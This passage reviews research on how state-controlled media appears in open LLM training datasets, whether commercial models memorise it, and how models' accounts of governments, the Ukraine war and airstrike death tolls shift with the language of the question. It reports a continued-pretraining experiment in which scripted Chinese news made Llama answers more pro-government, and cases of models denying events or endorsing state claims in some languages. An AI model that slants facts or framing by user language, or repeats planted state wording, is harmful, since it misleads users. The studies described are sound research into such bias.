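The timing fits the second shift well. But Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared reputable sites with misinformation sites, not independent state media with controlled state media. Li and colleagues inferred the blocking from page counts. Checking archived robots.txt files from a few large public broadcasters would probably settle the question, since outlets in the US, Australia, the UK, Canada and Ireland supply most of the independent English pages.

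State Media Monitor (2025) classifies 512 of the 606 state outlets it surveyed, about 85 percent, as captured or controlled. If a crawl drew equally on every outlet, these outlets would therefore supply about 85 percent of its text. Their share was much lower in 2013 because a few big independent broadcasters supplied so many pages, and it moved towards 85 percent once those broadcasters withdrew.

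### The American outlets in the controlled group

Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year. This matters most for the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and counted as independent until 2025. Even a Voice of America report from 2014 is therefore labeled as controlled. As a result, 58 percent of the American pages in English count as controlled, or about 9.2 million pages, which is more than all of Russia's.

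State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), a profile updated in October 2026, supports the new label by citing reported interference by government-appointed managers in Voice of America's editorial decisions. For example, NPR reported that an executive had urged editors of the Persian service not to book guests who might criticise President Trump. The profile applies the label only to the agency's federal broadcasters and says that the separate corporations the agency funds, such as Radio Free Asia, need their own assessments. WorldStateMedia lists those corporations' websites under the agency and gives them the agency's label, so some of the pages it counts as controlled come from outlets whose status is unsettled.

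With the labels from 2022, the controlled share still rises, from 33 to 82 percent, but the choice of labels changes the final figure by 11 points.

A bigger limitation is that the dataset leaves out private media, which dominate the news in the United States and many other countries. The share of controlled outlets in all news text would be more informative than their share in state media, but Li and colleagues did not calculate it.

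### Small languages

State media make up a much larger share of the web in some languages with little text online. They supply 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3 percent of Turkmen pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages. The share is 1.0 percent in Russian and 0.2 percent in Chinese, where state media publish a great deal but so do many others.

State media can make up a high share of a language's pages without being under government control. They account for 7.7 percent of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.8 percent in Māori, and all of those pages come from independent broadcasters. By contrast, about 59 percent of the Uyghur state media pages and 60 percent of the Belarusian ones come from government-controlled outlets, and nearly all the rest come from outlets without a label.

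FineWeb-2 has only 166,000 Uyghur pages in total, so state media's 17.8 percent share amounts to about 30,000 articles. A government that wanted to influence how models write in such a language would need to publish very little. But a model trained on so little Uyghur may rely mostly on what it learned in other languages, which would make the high share matter less.

### Two accounts of Crimea

Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state media on Crimea. A language model extracted factual statements from 269,001 articles, and software grouped the statements by topic. The researchers told the model to discard opinions and editorial commentary, so the remaining differences are in what each side presents as fact.

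In English, the Russian outlets have 215,984 articles and the Ukrainian ones have 4,066. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics contain only Russian statements. Russian outlets such as RT cover the whole world in English, including the Libyan civil war and Edward Snowden's asylum, while the Ukrainian outlets write mostly about Ukraine. Even on most Crimea topics, 95 to 99 percent of the statements are Russian.

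Russian and Ukrainian media describe the same events in incompatible terms. One Russian outlet says Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one says Russia "annexed" it. Russian articles on the 2014 referendum give the turnout and a vote of about 97 percent for joining Russia, while Ukrainian articles stress pressure from the Russian military. In November 2018, Russian ships seized three Ukrainian vessels near the Kerch Strait. In the Russian account, the vessels illegally crossed Russia's maritime border; in the Ukrainian account, Russian ships fired on them. Russian articles about the bridge across the strait are full of technical specifications and construction milestones, while Ukrainian articles describe Crimea, where the bridge leads, as illegally annexed.

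The domestic press is more balanced, with 31,000 articles in Russian and 17,951 in Ukrainian. Each side concentrates on the topics that suit it. Russian outlets supply 96 percent of the statements about the bridge and 65 percent of those about the referendum. Ukrainian outlets supply 68 percent of the statements about the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, which Russia has banned as extremist.

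The framings clearly differ, and in English the Russian state's version is far more plentiful than the Ukrainian state's. But the comparison excludes private newspapers, encyclopedias and international organisations, which have also written about the annexation of Crimea in English, so it doesn't show that most accounts of the annexation in a model's training text are Russian.

### Looking for the wording instead

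Counting state media by web address misses copies published on other sites. For example, WorldStateMedia does not include articles from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that are reprinted on commercial websites. Waight and colleagues searched for state-coordinated text wherever it appeared, using two collections. The first contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. They ran in both party and commercial papers, so readers would not necessarily know the state had written them. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and distributes approved news.

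The team compared both with the Chinese part of CulturaX, about 189 million documents in an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. They listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and scored the overlap between two documents from 0 (no runs in common) to 1 (the same runs in the same proportions). They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. This threshold is low because a web page also contains menus, advertisements and other articles. To check it, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86 percent involved copying, either of one document by the other or of a common source by both, and the other assistant judged that 95 percent did.

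The search found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64 percent of the total. Documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions matched more often, at rates between 3 and 24 percent depending on the name or term. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The overall rate therefore understates how much state wording is in the training text on the subjects where the state cares most about wording.

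In its announcement, Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2026) highlights that state-scripted news was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio counts state text found anywhere, but Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's wording the same way they searched for the state's, the ratio was about 12, which is a fairer figure and still a large gap.

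### Why the two counts differ

State outlets supply 0.2 percent of Chinese pages by one count, while state-coordinated wording appears in 1.64 percent by the other. The datasets differ, but most of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Only 12 percent of the documents with matching wording were on a known Chinese government or news site. The true share may be higher because the list of sites was incomplete, but a search by web address would still miss most of the state's wording.

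State media text spreads well beyond state media's own sites. Of the ten sites with the most matches, the first is owned by the Beijing committee of the Communist Party and the second is Xinhua, but the others include a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The ten account for less than 1 percent of the matches, and the rest are scattered across a very large number of sites.

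Most matches are partial, and Waight and colleagues think they arise less often from copying whole articles than from official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet as the standard way to write about politics. A company's notice about a party meeting could match because it repeats the approved wording, and a critical article could match because it quotes an official statement at length. The 1.64 percent therefore measures the reach of the state's language, which is broader than the reach of its journalism. The figure is too low in another respect, because the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state publishes. A separate search for text from Xinhua and the main state television news produced higher match rates.

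For a developer, this means that blocking a list of state websites would remove only a small part of the state's wording.

### Have commercial models seen this text?

CulturaX is open, but the training text of ChatGPT and Claude is not. Companies might have noticed the state-coordinated text and excluded it, as Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* explains, so the researchers tested whether the models could reproduce it.

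They used a statistical method to choose 1,000 phrases, each 20 words long, that best distinguish state-coordinated text from the rest of CulturaX. They chose another 1,000 that are typical of other Chinese web text, many of them boilerplate, such as notices that an article represents only its author's views. They then gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and asked it to continue. A phrase counted as memorised if fewer than 40 percent of the characters had to be changed to turn the model's continuation into the real one.

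Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state-coordinated phrases. They completed these at least as often as the ordinary phrases, even though the ordinary phrases include disclaimers that appear all over the Chinese web. A few percent is more than it seems, because models can recite only a small fraction of what they have read.

The 40 percent threshold for counting a phrase as memorised is fairly generous. In one example, the real phrase refers to countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence. A model's version, about countries that want to develop while keeping their own unique culture, still counted as memorised. The threshold was the same for both sets of phrases, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either rate alone.

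The models have almost certainly seen these political slogans, rather than just guessing their formulaic endings. Waight and colleagues estimated how predictable the phrases were and found the state-coordinated ones less predictable than the ordinary ones. They also found some recitation of randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which are much harder to guess. The test can't show whether the models saw the wording in a state newspaper or on a machinery company's website.

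The team later repeated the phrase test on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer models recited more, according to the project's page *Memorization Evidence*. Unlike the older models, they also received an explicit instruction to continue the text without comment, so some of the increase may come from the prompt.

### Presence and influence

A model that can recite a slogan may have learned it as something Chinese officials say, and may describe Chinese politics quite differently when a user asks a question. Training text also contains opposing accounts, and post-training can change which of them the model repeats. To show that state media influences a model's answers, researchers have to change the training text. Waight and colleagues did this with a small open model, whose answers became more favourable to the Chinese government after further training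 on scripted news. Li and colleagues did not train any models on their articles, so their page counts measure only exposure.

The amount of state media in commercial models' training data is uncertain. A company may filter Common Crawl more strictly than FineWeb's developers did, repeat the sources it considers reliable, or add books and other text that are not on the open web. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* reports that some news publishers block every major AI crawler except that of a company they have a licensing agreement with. The independent journalism that has disappeared from Common Crawl may therefore still be in the training data of some commercial models but not others, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

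## Does the language of the question change the account of events?

Outsiders can't search the training text of ChatGPT or Claude, but they can ask either one the same question in two languages. If a model learned about a government mostly from that government's own press, its answers should be more favorable to the government in the language of that press than in another.

A reviewer of the paper by Waight and colleagues thought this outcome too predictable to be interesting. The researchers replied that it was far from certain. A multilingual model uses largely the same parameters for all its languages, and post-training changes those parameters for every language at once, so either could have evened out the differences between languages.

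These tests are partly experimental. The researcher chooses the language, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the change of language or from the translation of the question. But most of the evidence on why a language has its effect is correlational. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested five models in three languages, warns against reading its measured differences as a pure effect of language, because it could not fully separate the language from the particular form of the questionnaire.

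### China, in Chinese and in English

In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the two answers to each question and chose the one that reflected more positively on its subject. The team translated every answer into the other language and showed each pair in a single language, to hide which language each answer was originally in.

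The assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time on 70 questions about China, but 52.8 percent of the time on 191 questions about other subjects, which is no different from guessing. The second result suggests that GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

The team then used model judges to compare four models' answers to 828 questions about six countries. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable to China in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus, and in 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for the more capable GPT-4o. The effect was larger in each company's stronger model. Claude Opus graded the Claude models and GPT-4o graded the GPT models, which could have been a problem, but correcting the results with human labels barely changed them.

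The comparisons showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. For Russia and North Korea, the answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable in 53.5 to 77.8 percent of comparisons, depending on the country and model. So the language of the question can also change how a model describes China's partners. This may be due to Chinese state media, but it could also be due to the opinions of ordinary Chinese speakers.

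Researchers' questions may not resemble what people ask. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 822 Chinese-language prompts from WildChat (a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT) and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

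Such questions make up a small share of chatbot use. The team estimates that about 1.7 percent of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat opened with a prompt about Chinese politics. It found 98 such conversations in a hand-labelled sample. In 46 of them, users asked ChatGPT to write something, often for school or work, and in 29 they sought information or an opinion. Much of the slant may therefore reach people through essays and reports that do not mention a chatbot.

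State control also removes text, so models can't learn from the criticism that censors delete. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, describe this as censorship bias, in which a model trained on censored text becomes less likely to reflect the views that censors prohibit. They built a classifier that distinguishes sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91 percent accuracy and used it to evaluate popular models, all of which showed signs of the bias. This finding complements the favourability results because an answer can leave out forbidden views without praising anyone. But censored and uncensored text may differ in style as well as in opinion, and a classifier can pick up on style.

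### Thirty-seven countries

China could be a special case, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, including Sweden, Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Brazil. They excluded more widely shared languages, such as Spanish and Arabic, because text in those languages comes from many media systems. Four models answered about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and a language model judged which answer was more favourable to the country. The team then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

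The less free a country's press, the more often the models' answers were more favourable in the country's own language than in English. For countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

English was a questionable baseline because English-language writers might be unusually harsh about authoritarian governments, which would make answers in Turkmen or Vietnamese look favourable. The team therefore repeated 30 percent of the questions using Spanish and then Chinese as the baseline. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet with the Chinese baseline.

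Asking the models about other countries was the more informative check. If they were simply blander in some languages, their answers in those languages should also have been more favourable to the United States and China. Mostly they were not, and the link with press freedom largely disappeared. But answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom, so the effect isn't limited to answers about the home government.

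The effect was also much weaker for questions about named leaders than for those about countries and institutions. The Claude models stayed near 50 percent on leaders, which the team attributes to the models' tendency to avoid judging politicians.

The evidence from countries with the least media freedom is limited, because only six of the 37 countries (India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye and Vietnam) are in the index's lowest category and four more are in the next. Countries with controlled media also differ from the others in wealth, region and the amount of text they publish online. The team got similar results with five other measures of media freedom and censorship, but a correlation across 37 countries does not prove causation, whichever measure is used.

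Waight and colleagues ran this audit in early 2025 on four models that are now old. When the paper came out in 2026, they reran their analyses on newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic and added recent ones from DeepSeek and xAI. They report in Good Authority that the findings held. Their chart for GPT-5.5, which covers 38 countries, has the same slope as before. The less open a country's media, the more the answers in its language favour those in power. The language effect has therefore persisted across several generations of models. The team publishes the new results on the project's website, where readers can compare the models.

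### One war in 112 languages

The questions in those audits were about governments and leaders. Chupilkin instead asked three recent models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, about a single contested event, the war in Ukraine. In September 2026, each model scored its agreement with the twenty paired statements in 112 languages, ten times per statement, for a total of 67,200 scores. On the balance score, a more negative number means a stronger lean towards Ukraine, and zero means equal agreement with both sides.

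| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

Answers in every language leaned towards Ukraine, so someone who asks in Russian still gets those that agree much more with Ukraine's case than with Russia's. In these results, "Russia-leaning" means only less pro-Ukrainian than average.

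Chupilkin also gave each country a score by averaging its official languages, and the mean across countries was −47.92. Russian is only about 3 points from that mean, while Ukrainian is almost 23 points from it in the other direction, so most of the 25.5-point gap between them comes from Ukrainian being unusual. Mandarin is further from the mean than Russian, in the same direction. These results count against the idea that Russian state media dominate the models' Russian answers, possibly because exiles, independent outlets and Ukrainians also write a great deal in Russian.

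The country scores follow real political divisions:

| Compared with | Countries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favourable view of Russia, 2024 | 35 | 0.569 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.384 |
| Aid to Ukraine relative to GDP | 41 | −0.707 |

In countries whose languages produce more Russia-leaning answers, people tend to like Russia more, and governments tend to support Ukraine less. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between two measures, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is about 32 percent for public opinion, 15 percent for UN votes and 50 percent for aid.

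These figures are less certain than they look. Chupilkin gives a 95 percent interval of 0.441 to 0.623 for public opinion, but it covers only the choice of topics and the variation between repeated answers, and treats the 35 countries as fixed. A conventional interval treating the countries as a sample would run from about 0.29 to 0.76, which still excludes zero.

Countries that share a language aren't independent cases either, since every country whose only official language is Spanish gets the same score. Averaging the countries with the same official languages made all three correlations slightly stronger, so the shared scores don't seem to be inflating them.

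### Small languages and the middle of the scale

A bigger worry is that the models may handle some of these languages poorly. A model that can't interpret a statement in Sango might give middling scores to both sides of a pair. That would pull the balance towards zero, and because every balance is negative, the shift would count as leaning towards Russia even though it came from poor comprehension.

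The Central African Republic shows how much the language of the question could matter. It has the most Russia-leaning score of any country, −38.25, and its official languages are Sango and French. If the score is the plain average of the two, the French score must be about −49.2, slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country's, so the country's place at the top of the list is due entirely to Sango.

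Suppose that 56 percent of the time the models treated Sango statements as they treated French ones, and otherwise scored both sides equally. The balance would be 0.56 × −49.2, or about −27.5, almost exactly what Chupilkin found. Confusion could therefore explain the score without any Russian influence, though this doesn't prove that it does. Chupilkin notes that Russian military personnel have supported the Central African Republic's armed forces and calls the overlap suggestive, but it is hard to see how that support would have produced enough pro-Russian text in Sango to affect three American models.

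The problem could affect the broader correlations too. Many languages with little text online are official in African and Asian countries, whose governments have abstained in UN votes on Ukraine more often than European governments. If the models are weakest in those languages, that weakness alone would produce some correlation with the votes. The three models rank countries similarly, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because all three probably have trouble with the same languages.

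Chupilkin did not test whether the models' command of each language affected the results. All three correlations kept the same direction when he excluded every country that has English, French or Spanish as an official language. That excludes the Central African Republic, where Sango is spoken, but keeps many other countries with small languages. A better check would add pairs of statements that are unrelated to Russia and on which the models have a clear preference in English. If that preference also shrank in Sango, the models' command of Sango would be the likely cause.

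The aid result is the hardest to explain by how well the models handle each language. Most of the 41 donors are rich countries, whose languages the models handle well, and the correlation is strongest there. Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland have the most pro-Ukrainian scores after Ukraine itself. The models are probably not better at Latvian than at Spanish, so something in the text written in these languages seems to affect the scores.

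### How many people died in an airstrike

*How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2025) tests factual answers rather than the attitudes that agreement scores measure. Steinert and Kazenwadel selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of conflict events. They gave GPT-3.5 the date and place of each strike and asked how many people had died, 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

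Steinert and Kazenwadel found that estimated death tolls were 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, give or take 11 points, and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, give or take 12. These percentages are relative to the average of the two estimates, so the Hebrew figure was about 29 percent below the Arabic one.

GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. It gave 50 such answers in Hebrew compared with 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish compared with none in Kurdish. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes on Kurds, it often reversed attacker and victim by describing an incident in which the Kurdish militant group PKK killed 13 Turks in a cave.

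The details also differed when the researchers asked a more open question about what had happened in each Israeli strike. The Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often.

A model's weak command of small languages can't easily explain these results. The attacker's language produced the lower tolls in both conflicts, even though Turkish has far more speakers than Kurdish and Hebrew has far fewer than Arabic.

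GPT-3.5 gave death tolls for Israeli strikes that were too high in Hebrew and much too high in Arabic. The Arabic press does not seem to be the source of the inflated figures. Steinert and Kazenwadel collected Arabic news from the day of each strike and the three days after it, and the tolls reported there matched those in the database, which relies largely on international reporting. GPT-3.5 had apparently given small strikes the tolls of larger, better-known ones, or running totals for a whole conflict. Arabic text probably contains more about such events, so the errors were larger in Arabic.

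By contrast, the researchers found a death toll in the Turkish news for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. Such sparse reporting would explain why GPT-3.5 so often denied that the event happened or described a different one. The researchers could not make the same comparison for Hebrew and Kurdish because the news archive they used covers neither language.

So a country's media can affect a model's account of an event through which events they cover and how often, even if every article is accurate. A small check with GPT-4, on ten strikes from each conflict, was consistent with this. Both models are old, though, and a chatbot that searches the web would probably do better on a strike with a known date and place.

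### The same document in Russian and Ukrainian

None of these tests holds the facts constant while the language changes. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, came close by having ChatGPT 5.2 analyse the English version of a statement in two separate conversations, one otherwise entirely in Russian and the other in Ukrainian. Dozens of Ukrainian civil society groups and activists had published the statement in May 2019, listing "red lines" for the newly elected president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These included territorial concessions to Russia and delays in joining NATO.

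ChatGPT gave the same account in Russian and Ukrainian of what the statement contained, who had signed it and whom it addressed. But in Russian, it called the signatories a "quasi-elite" whose "ideological supervision" replaces the people's mandate, while in Ukrainian it called them a "professionalized pro-Western civic elite" that restrains power from below. The Russian description resembles what Russian state media say about Western-funded organisations in Ukraine, and the Ukrainian one resembles Western political science.

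The Russian and Ukrainian responses differ in framing, in Entman's sense, because they present the same facts but identify a different problem and make a different moral judgment. The test covered only one document, one model and one conversation in each language, so another attempt might have produced a smaller contrast. ChatGPT also translated the statement before analysing it, and its own Russian or Ukrainian wording may have influenced the analysis. Repeating the test fifty times with a dozen documents would take little effort and show whether the contrast is typical.

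Adapting a model to a country does not necessarily prevent this kind of switch. In *Friend or Foe*, the Ukrainian-oriented model was least resistant to Russian disinformation when prompted in Russian. The study attributes this mainly to the mix of training text, the languages it covers and the prompt format. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, so a model that is reliable only in Ukrainian would leave some of them exposed to disinformation. The switch is even sharper in Russia's chatbot Alice, which refuses to answer in English but endorses Kremlin claims in Russian.

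### Speakers, journalists or the state?

Bad translation probably doesn't explain all of these results, though it could explain any one of them. Waight and colleagues had the judge read each pair of answers in both languages. They also had GPT-4o translate 108 questions into each national language and back, and dropped the languages it handled less reliably. The effect for the Claude models was weaker but still present when the judge read the answers in the national language.

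Steinert and Kazenwadel asked native speakers to check a sample of questions and answers, and their study compares numbers, which are harder to distort in translation than tone. Chupilkin relied on automatic checks. Removing any one pair of statements barely changed the ranking of countries, so a single mistranslated pair can't explain it. But if the software translates a language badly throughout, that language's score could still be wrong.

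Public opinion among a language's speakers is a more serious rival explanation. People write what they believe, so a model trained on their posts and comments could pick up their views without reading any state media. This explanation predicts Chupilkin's correlation with survey results, and the study provides no way to distinguish it from information warfare, the cause Chupilkin proposes.

The 37-country audit offers slightly stronger evidence, because its questions about other countries ruled out the possibility that models are generally more positive in some languages. But they could not rule out patriotism. If people in less free countries are more patriotic online, or more afraid to criticise their government, the models' answers would follow the same pattern. Public opinion and state media are also hard to separate even in principle, because years of controlled news affect what people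 believe and write. Waight and colleagues therefore also trained a small model on scripted news and compared it with versions trained on other Chinese text.

Ordinary journalism can also produce a language effect, without any state control. Danish newspapers criticise Danish ministers every day, while most people writing about Denmark in English have no reason to. This difference could explain why the GPT models were less favourable in the languages of the freest countries. Waight and colleagues similarly suggest that competition between news outlets encourages negative coverage. If so, the contrast between Denmark and Turkmenistan comes partly from free criticism in Denmark and only partly from state control in Turkmenistan.

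Press control helps explain why governments that control their media look better in their own languages, but a strong language effect alone is not a sign of propaganda. The most extreme score in Chupilkin's data is for Ukrainian, and Ukraine's press, even under wartime restrictions, is much freer than Russia's. Ukrainian journalists and readers have obvious reasons to describe the invasion as they do, whatever their government asks of them.

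In a side test, Waight and colleagues looked for the same effect in a more routine subject, childhood vaccination. They asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age a child should get each dose of various vaccines. Recommended ages differ between countries, and health ministries publish them in standard wording. The results again suggest that the more a language's speakers are concentrated in a single country, the more likely a model is to give that country's official schedule.

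## Does the slant come from the training text or from later tuning?

An experiment that changes one stage of training and leaves the others alone can show whether a model's slant comes from state media, from the opinions of ordinary speakers or from the company that tuned it, which comparing the model's answers in two languages can't. Two studies from 2026 come close to this design and seem to contradict each other. Waight and colleagues added Chinese news to a model's pretraining text, and its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training and found hardly any preference for China beforehand.

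If the slant comes from post-training, it results from the company's own choices, and another company could avoid it by tuning the same base model differently. If it comes from the training text, both companies' models could inherit it.

### Adding scripted news to a model

Training a large model from scratch on several mixes of text is too expensive for most university researchers. Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

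- One read scripted news, the articles that Chinese newspapers ran on instructions from the central government.
- One read other articles from the state-controlled press, which the team had matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
- One read ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, without any that overlapped with the state's wording.

All three versions then received the same short post-training on 6,706 general instructions with answers, mostly in English, so any difference between them should come from the added text. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a Llama 2 that had the same post-training but no extra Chinese text.

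After 6,400 examples, the version trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time (50 percent would mean no effect). Each example was a passage of at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so the training used no more than about 3.3 million tokens, far fewer than pretraining normally uses.

The other two versions also became more favourable to the government, but less so. Part of the shift therefore comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and the rest from scripting or something correlated with it. The articles were matched loosely, on topics as broad as "local politics", so the scripted ones may have dealt more with party leaders than the articles paired with them.

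After 64,000 examples, the models answered two questions as follows (in translation):

| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power | "To a certain extent" |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country that reflects "people's democracy" | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
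| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system | Yes, but many rules are unfair, and candidates need government approval |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party | Yes, voting is free in "a multi-party system" |

The answers about autocracy fit the overall result, but those about elections fit it less well, because ordinary web text produced a more favorable answer than unscripted state news did. The web-text answer was also misleading, since Chinese voters can't choose between competing parties.

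The scripted news was in simplified Chinese, but it changed answers in other languages too. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share more tokens with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean, which shares fewer. English answers about China also shifted somewhat. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the model had not simply become more flattering about all governments.

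Waight and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The pattern also held when GPT-4o graded each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. So there is good evidence that this kind of text can cause a pro-government slant.

The Llama experiment does not show how large the effect is in a commercial model. The scripted news was the last text Llama was trained on before post-training, and later text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. In a commercial model's training data, state media is scattered among trillions of words.

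The post-training in the experiment was also very light. When the team translated the same instructions into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank. Those instructions had no obvious political purpose, so a company's far more extensive post-training might well weaken the effect further. But such training evidently doesn't remove the effect entirely, since ChatGPT and Claude still describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English.

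### The same models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent studied existing models rather than altering the training text. They used seven families of open models whose developers have released both the base model and the post-trained version. Three families are Western (Mistral from France, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4 from the United States) and four are Chinese (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4).

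The models judged short scenarios about two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A claims a navigation error, and B says the incursion was deliberate. The researchers used all 28 pairings of eight countries as A and B, and averaged over both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first answer.

Each scenario came with two opposite questions: which country acted more justifiably, and which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should name China in answer to the first and the other country in answer to the second, whereas a model merely drawn to the word "China" would name it both times. The main results use only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preference usually flipped between the two questions.

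The scores are log-odds, so zero means an even split and a positive score favours China. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their odds.

In English, the Chinese families scored as follows on favouring China:

| Model | Developer | Base | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
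| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen changed the most. Its base model scored −0.15, or odds of about 0.86 to 1, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After post-training, it scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the final odds. Because Qwen started slightly below even, its odds rose about 21-fold, equivalent to a score change of 3.06.

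All three Western model families moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. If that is the expected direction for a Western company, six of the seven families moved as their origin would predict. The exception was Yi, which also seemed to have moved towards China until Bladon and Bent corrected for how often it opens its answers with a bracket.

### One clear case and six weaker ones

Bladon and Bent say the six shifts are in the direction associated with the developer's "country or region". For the Western models, that means a shift against China, not necessarily one towards the developer's own country. Mistral, the French model, disfavoured France when prompted in English (a score of −1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45). The Western models also preferred Indonesia, Canada and Australia to China more strongly than they preferred the United States to China, which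 is the opposite of what one would expect if Meta and Google had tuned their models to be patriotic.

Six out of seven could also be a coincidence. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of each change gives p = 0.032, which is more convincing.

Both tests include GLM, whose base model Bladon and Bent consider doubtful. It had much stronger preferences between countries than the other base models, and it may have been trained on instruction data before its release. Without GLM, the count is five out of six (p = 0.22), and the test that uses sizes gives p of about 0.07.

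Mistral's results are doubtful for a different reason. Forced choice works only if the model is likely to reply with one of the letters offered. Mistral's base model gave the two letters a combined probability of 0.04 percent, and the post-trained version gave them 9 percent in English, so these scores reflect only a small share of the replies it might have given. In French the figure was 60 percent, so part of the model's apparent switch towards France may come from its being more likely to reply with one of the letters.

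As a check, Bladon and Bent let the post-trained models write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. Nearly every reply then contained a usable choice, and Mistral still disfavoured China, so its final score is more trustworthy than its starting score. The check weakened the result for Qwen, whose odds in China's favour were about 2.3 to 1 after reasoning instead of 18 to 1. Qwen's actual choices split almost evenly, because it tended to pick answer B regardless of which country that was. A user reading its answers might therefore notice much less slant than the 18 to 1 figure suggests.

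All the models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. The scenarios also omit Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where a Chinese company's post-training probably matters most. In the disputes they do cover, Qwen's preference was about as strong on routine matters such as maritime boundaries as on sensitive ones such as sovereignty. That looks more like a general leaning than rules about particular topics.

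### Do base models have hidden preferences?

A base model could score near zero and still have a preference. Qwen's base model gave the two letters a combined probability of 99.8 percent, so it replied in the right form. But its choice of letter might have depended little on the content, in which case averaging over both orders would produce a score near zero whatever the model had learned about China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training creates a preference or makes an existing one visible to their test.

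Research on other biases suggests that a hidden tendency is possible. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied seven biases triggered by hints in the prompt, such as a user suggesting an answer. Base models almost never followed the hints, but their internal activity contained weak traces of the biases. Tuning amplified these traces three- to fivefold and made them affect the answers. For most of the seven biases, though, the trace in the base models was barely above the baseline.

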